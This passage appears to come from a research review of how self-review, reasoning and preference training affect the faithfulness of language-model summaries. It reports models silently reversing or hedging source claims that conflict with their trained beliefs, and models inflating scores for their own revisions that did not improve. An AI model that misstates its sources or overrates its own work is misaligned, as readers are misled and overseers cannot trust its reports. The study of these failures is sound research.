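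The distinction is harder to make in practice. One human summary includes the conclusion "service is horrible", based on a reviewer's complaint about waiting over 20 minutes without an apology. A strict checker could reject it as an opinion the reviewer never stated. Two expert annotators agreed on the type of a pair 81.5% of the time, even after one of them had trimmed the passages to match.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can help readers, but argue that when someone asks only for a summary, its claims should keep the original's scope. Ferracane and colleagues think that whether an added inference is acceptable depends on the setting. Guessing that Johnny is the couple's son does little harm in a summary of a family chat. But in a summary of a medical consultation, inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar could affect the patient's treatment.

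## Do self-review and prior beliefs pull summaries away from the source?

Self-consistency's lower faithfulness scores may come from its review step, in which the model judges its own drafts. Rewording, length and lost context don't explain the scores, because self-consistency rewords about as much as the plain prompt, produces shorter summaries and always works from the full document. Iterative refinement also includes a review. Training is another possible cause, since a model that has learned that a claim is false may change the claim when summarizing a source that makes it.

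Self-review could cause losses in faithfulness as small as those that remain in Yuan and Zhang's results, but they did not test this. Prior beliefs can cause much larger losses, mainly when a document contradicts what the model has learned.

### How self-consistency chooses a summary

The judge in self-consistency scores the three candidate summaries for faithfulness (*F*), coverage (*C*), coherence (*H*) and concision (*K*), and the highest total wins. With the weights that Yuan and Zhang chose, the total is

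$$S = 0.35F + 0.35C + 0.15H + 0.15K$$

Suppose the candidates for the Harwick story are these:

- A: "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane bridge on 1 May to repair two cracked supports. It should reopen in September, and buses will run along Station Road until then."
- B: "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane bridge from 1 May to September to repair two cracked supports and will move buses to Station Road."
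- C: "Harwick council will close the Mill Lane bridge on 1 May to repair two cracked supports."

Candidate B is shorter and smoother than A, but it presents an expected reopening as certain and makes a temporary bus diversion sound permanent. The table's scores, out of 5, are invented to illustrate a judge that misses both faults. The last column shows what the totals would be if the judge took one point off B for faithfulness.

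| Candidate | Faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence | Concision | Total | Total with B's faults counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.65 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

B wins on the other criteria because all three candidates have the same faithfulness score. Such ties could be common, since the model judge that rated the finished summaries gave almost all of them near-perfect marks for faithfulness. Even a judge that detected more errors could pick an unfaithful summary under this rubric, because an extra point for coverage offsets a point lost on faithfulness.

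Equal faithfulness scores don't explain a loss by themselves, however. If the judge can't see differences in faithfulness and the other criteria are unrelated to it, the winner will on average be as faithful as the losers. For the winner to be worse, the judge's total has to be higher for less faithful candidates. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the expected faithfulness of the best-scoring candidate of three is

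$$\mu + 0.85\,r\,\sigma$$

Here *μ* is the candidates' average faithfulness, *σ* is the standard deviation of faithfulness among candidates for the same document, and *r* is the correlation between faithfulness and the judge's total. Excluding one column of doubtful scores, self-consistency averages 2.9 AlignScore points below the plain prompt (recalculated). The published table labels that column as news stories, but the scores are probably for the scientific papers. If *σ* were 20 points, an *r* of only −0.17 would produce that loss.

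A preference for brevity could create such a correlation, because cutting a condition is an easy way to shorten a sentence. The judge of the finished summaries rated the self-consistency summaries as more concise than those from the plain prompt and equally complete. This counts against the alternative that the reviewer picks fuller summaries with more unsupported claims.

All of this is a hypothesis. Yuan and Zhang report faithfulness scores for the winning summaries but not for the rejected ones, so we can't separate the effect of selection from that of the higher temperature. There may also be no real loss of faithfulness to explain, since the two doctoral students rated the self-consistency summaries at least as faithful as those from the plain prompt.

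The review step in iterative refinement puts even less weight on faithfulness. The published evaluation prompt lists no criteria for the score, and only the revision prompt mentions hallucination. A weak review could leave errors in the draft, but the draft comes from the plain prompt, so the final summary is less faithful than the draft only if the revisions introduce new errors.

### Models that revise their own text

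In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly criticize and revise their own work, and measured the effect. The tasks were translation, mathematics, and writing a text that included about 30 given concepts. Translation is the closest of these to summarization, because a translation must also be faithful to its source. The models translated 100 passages from each of four languages into English, then scored and revised their translations for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version.

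The scores run from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. If a model gives its translation of passage *i* a score of *ŝ*<sub>i</sub>, and the true score is *s*<sub>i</sub>, its bias over *n* passages is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)$$

A positive number means that the model overrates its own work. A second statistic, distance skewness, is 0 when the model overrates and underrates itself symmetrically and 1 when its errors are all equal and in the same direction. Xu and colleagues mostly used an automatic comparison with reference translations as the true score. For three models, a graduate student also rated 50 translations from Yoruba before the first revision and after the last, with these results:

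| Model | Bias before | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three, although the models rated their own work more and more highly. In one passage, a scientist reports that some mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4's first translation said the opposite, that healthy rats had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but did not correct the error. GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

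Xu and colleagues attribute the growing bias to models favoring their own text, but the procedure would inflate the scores anyway. If scores are partly random and a model keeps a revision only when its score goes up, the scores will rise even when the text doesn't improve. They also define bias relative to the true score, rather than the score the model would give someone else's text, so part of the bias may be general leniency.

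Either explanation would matter for summarization, because a model can polish a summary's wording without correcting its content. Xu and colleagues found that self-revision made text more fluent and easier to understand, but accuracy stayed about the same. Their results therefore better explain why a review might not help than why it would do harm.

Self-revision worked better on faults that are easy to check. In the writing task, about 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempts included every required concept, and this rose to around 20% by the fifth round. A model reviewing a summary may likewise notice a missing fact more easily than a claim that has become slightly too broad. The bias was smaller in larger models and when the model received accurate outside feedback, which may partly explain why ReFeed's detailed feedback works.

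The arrangement of the steps matters as well. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024) tested whether a model drafts, criticizes and refines a summary better with a separate prompt for each step or with one prompt for all three. Separate prompts won 77 of 100 comparisons. With a single prompt, the first drafts were often poor, perhaps because the model wrote them to be improved later. The comparisons measured overall quality, not faithfulness. The arrangement of prompts also can't explain the lower scores of iterative refinement, which already uses separate prompts.

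In the test by Liu and colleagues, more recent models wrote slightly more faithful summaries with self-review than without it, though the difference could be chance. The review prompt listed the faults to look for, and the model revised only once, without trying to raise a score. When the same models acted as judges, they preferred human summaries to their own, so a model doesn't always favor its own text.

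### Sources that contradict the model

A model's training also affects how it handles a claim it has learned to treat as false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of invented documents that differ only in their central claim. In one document, the claim agrees with what models have generally learned to treat as true, and in the other it conflicts with it. For example, one document might report that the Earth orbits the Sun and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions.

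The models had to summarize each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. It counted as unfaithful if it weakened the claim, called it false, added a correction, treated the document as fiction or satire, or reported the opposite. Refusals counted as unfaithful too. The main measure is the gap between the two kinds of document:

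$$\text{gap} = \text{share faithful when the claim agrees} - \text{share faithful when it conflicts}$$

A gap of zero means the model's beliefs make no difference. Subtracting one share from the other also removes the effect of habits that affect both kinds of document equally, such as hedging everything.

A language model labeled the summaries. Five people also labeled 100 of them, and their majority verdict on faithfulness matched the model's in every case.

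With a plain instruction to summarize, all 22 model versions had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some summaries reversed the source's claim without indicating the change. One document reported that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o wrote that the study "found consistent evidence refuting" this, even though that version of the prompt told it to report only what the document states.

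### Reasoning before the summary

Zahraei and colleagues also had the models write out step-by-step reasoning about what the document claims before writing the summary. The gap grew in 17 of the 22 versions. The table shows the gap in percentage points for seven of them, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Faithful when the claim agrees | Faithful when it conflicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
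| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% → 95.0% | 69.6% → 54.3% | 26.1 → 40.7 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 96.2% → 95.9% | 75.1% → 66.1% | 21.1 → 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% → 96.3% | 83.2% → 71.6% | 15.8 → 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% → 98.3% | 78.6% → 77.2% | 20.5 → 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% → 42.4% | 66.7% → 10.3% | 32.3 → 32.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 96.4% → 96.4% | 73.2% → 74.4% | 23.2 → 22.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 96.6% → 95.4% | 65.2% → 68.9% | 31.4 → 26.5 |

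Zahraei and colleagues conclude that reasoning strengthens the override in larger models and makes smaller ones more hesitant. Llama 3.1 8B fits this description, since with reasoning it weakened the claim in 18.0% of its summaries of conflicting documents and reversed it in only 1.5%. But size doesn't explain the exceptions in the table, because the gap shrank for Tulu 3 at both 8B and 70B.

Claude showed the largest change of all, although its gap stayed nearly constant. With reasoning, it often argued that a document was untrustworthy and then described it as fabricated or satirical instead of reporting the claim. It did this even to many documents that agreed with it. The suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had made up all the studies, but a faithful summary would still report what the document states.

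Reasoning made some of the changes easier for a reader to notice. Llama 3.1 70B silently reversed the claim in 27.5% of its summaries of conflicting documents on health, science and social stereotypes without reasoning, and in 14.0% with it. Hedges and added corrections together rose from at most 17% to 47%. GPT-4o's silent reversals on the same topics fell from 14.5% to 6.2%. Reversals and hedges count as equally unfaithful in the gap, although a reversal is far more misleading.

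The definition of a hedge is also strict. A summary that adds "according to the document" to a finding the document presents as confirmed can count as unfaithful, though many editors would consider such attribution good practice.

The results for agreeing documents may be more relevant to ordinary summaries. Reasoning lowered faithfulness there in 21 of the 22 versions and left it unchanged in the other. Excluding Claude's results, most of the failures were hedges. The median drop was about two points (recalculated), which resembles the small losses Yuan and Zhang found, but the two studies' scales measure different things, and their chain-of-thought prompt told the model not to write down its reasoning.

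### Preference training and firm beliefs

The gap grew most during training on preferences between answers (DPO). Zahraei and colleagues tested four models after training on example answers, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the gap without reasoning at each stage.

| Model | Example answers | DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
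| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the gap arises because the preference data marks faithful summaries of harmful or false claims as the worse answers. To test safety training's role, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the safety examples. After DPO, removing these examples reduced the gap on safety topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points but raised it on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. They call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but about four fifths of the gap there remained without it.

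The choice of preferred answers matters. When Zahraei and colleagues reran Tulu 3 8B's DPO stage with faithful summaries as the preferred answers, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that DPO can make summaries more faithful when the preferences reward faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues did not measure whether the retrained model became less capable or less safe.

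The gap almost disappeared on 306 pairs about contested subjects, such as whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness. It averaged −0.4 points without reasoning and 0.6 with it. Zahraei and colleagues infer that a model overrides a source only when it holds a firm belief. This is plausible, but they grouped the claims by topic instead of measuring each model's confidence. The contested group includes the claim that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated for political purposes, which many models probably treat as false. With reasoning, Claude was also faithful to only 30.7% of the conflicting documents in this group, and its gap stayed small because it was about as unfaithful to the documents paired with them.

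An experiment on Gemma 3 27B suggests that the override can be reduced without retraining the model. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on paired documents and found a consistent difference between conflicting and agreeing claims. At one layer, this difference was associated with words like "according" on one side and "despite" and "unfortunately" on the other. Adjusting the model's activity along such a difference raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 test cases, though a much stronger adjustment removed the benefit.

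### From invented studies to ordinary documents

On real text, reasoning had the opposite effect. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words each. Reasoning made all seven models' summaries more faithful. The average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5%, and GPT-4o's share fell from 39.0% to 23.8%. Silent reversals almost vanished, with two in 4,592 responses, and hedging became the most common fault. The posts weren't paired with posts the models would agree with, so these figures may include hedging unrelated to the models' beliefs. Even so, they show that reasoning doesn't always make a model less faithful to claims it rejects.

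The wording of the prompt matters too. Nearly all of Yuan and Zhang's prompts warn against adding information, but the prompts behind the gaps above do not. When Zahraei and colleagues told the models to report only what the document states and add no judgment, faithfulness to conflicting documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 69.6% to 86.8% for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell from 86.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 3 12B, because the instruction also ruled out the separate disclaimers that had counted as faithful. Zahraei and colleagues did not combine this instruction with reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning would undo the improvement.

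Prior beliefs are also unlikely to explain much of the difference between Yuan and Zhang's prompts, because few news stories, chats or how-to articles contradict what a model has learned. Reasoning lowered faithfulness to such documents by 15.3 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.4 points for GPT-4o. If they made up one document in twenty, the loss over all documents would be about 0.8 points for Llama and less than 0.1 for GPT-4o.

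Changing a claim, such as turning "the Sun orbits the Earth" into its opposite, is also a different fault from inventing one, such as adding "rust" to the Harwick story. Beliefs could cause additions as well. The julienne summary's remark that uniform sticks cook evenly is sensible general knowledge, but it isn't in the article. Zahraei and colleagues checked only what happened to the central claim. A summary that kept the claim but invented a detail about the study could still count as faithful, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes models invent more.
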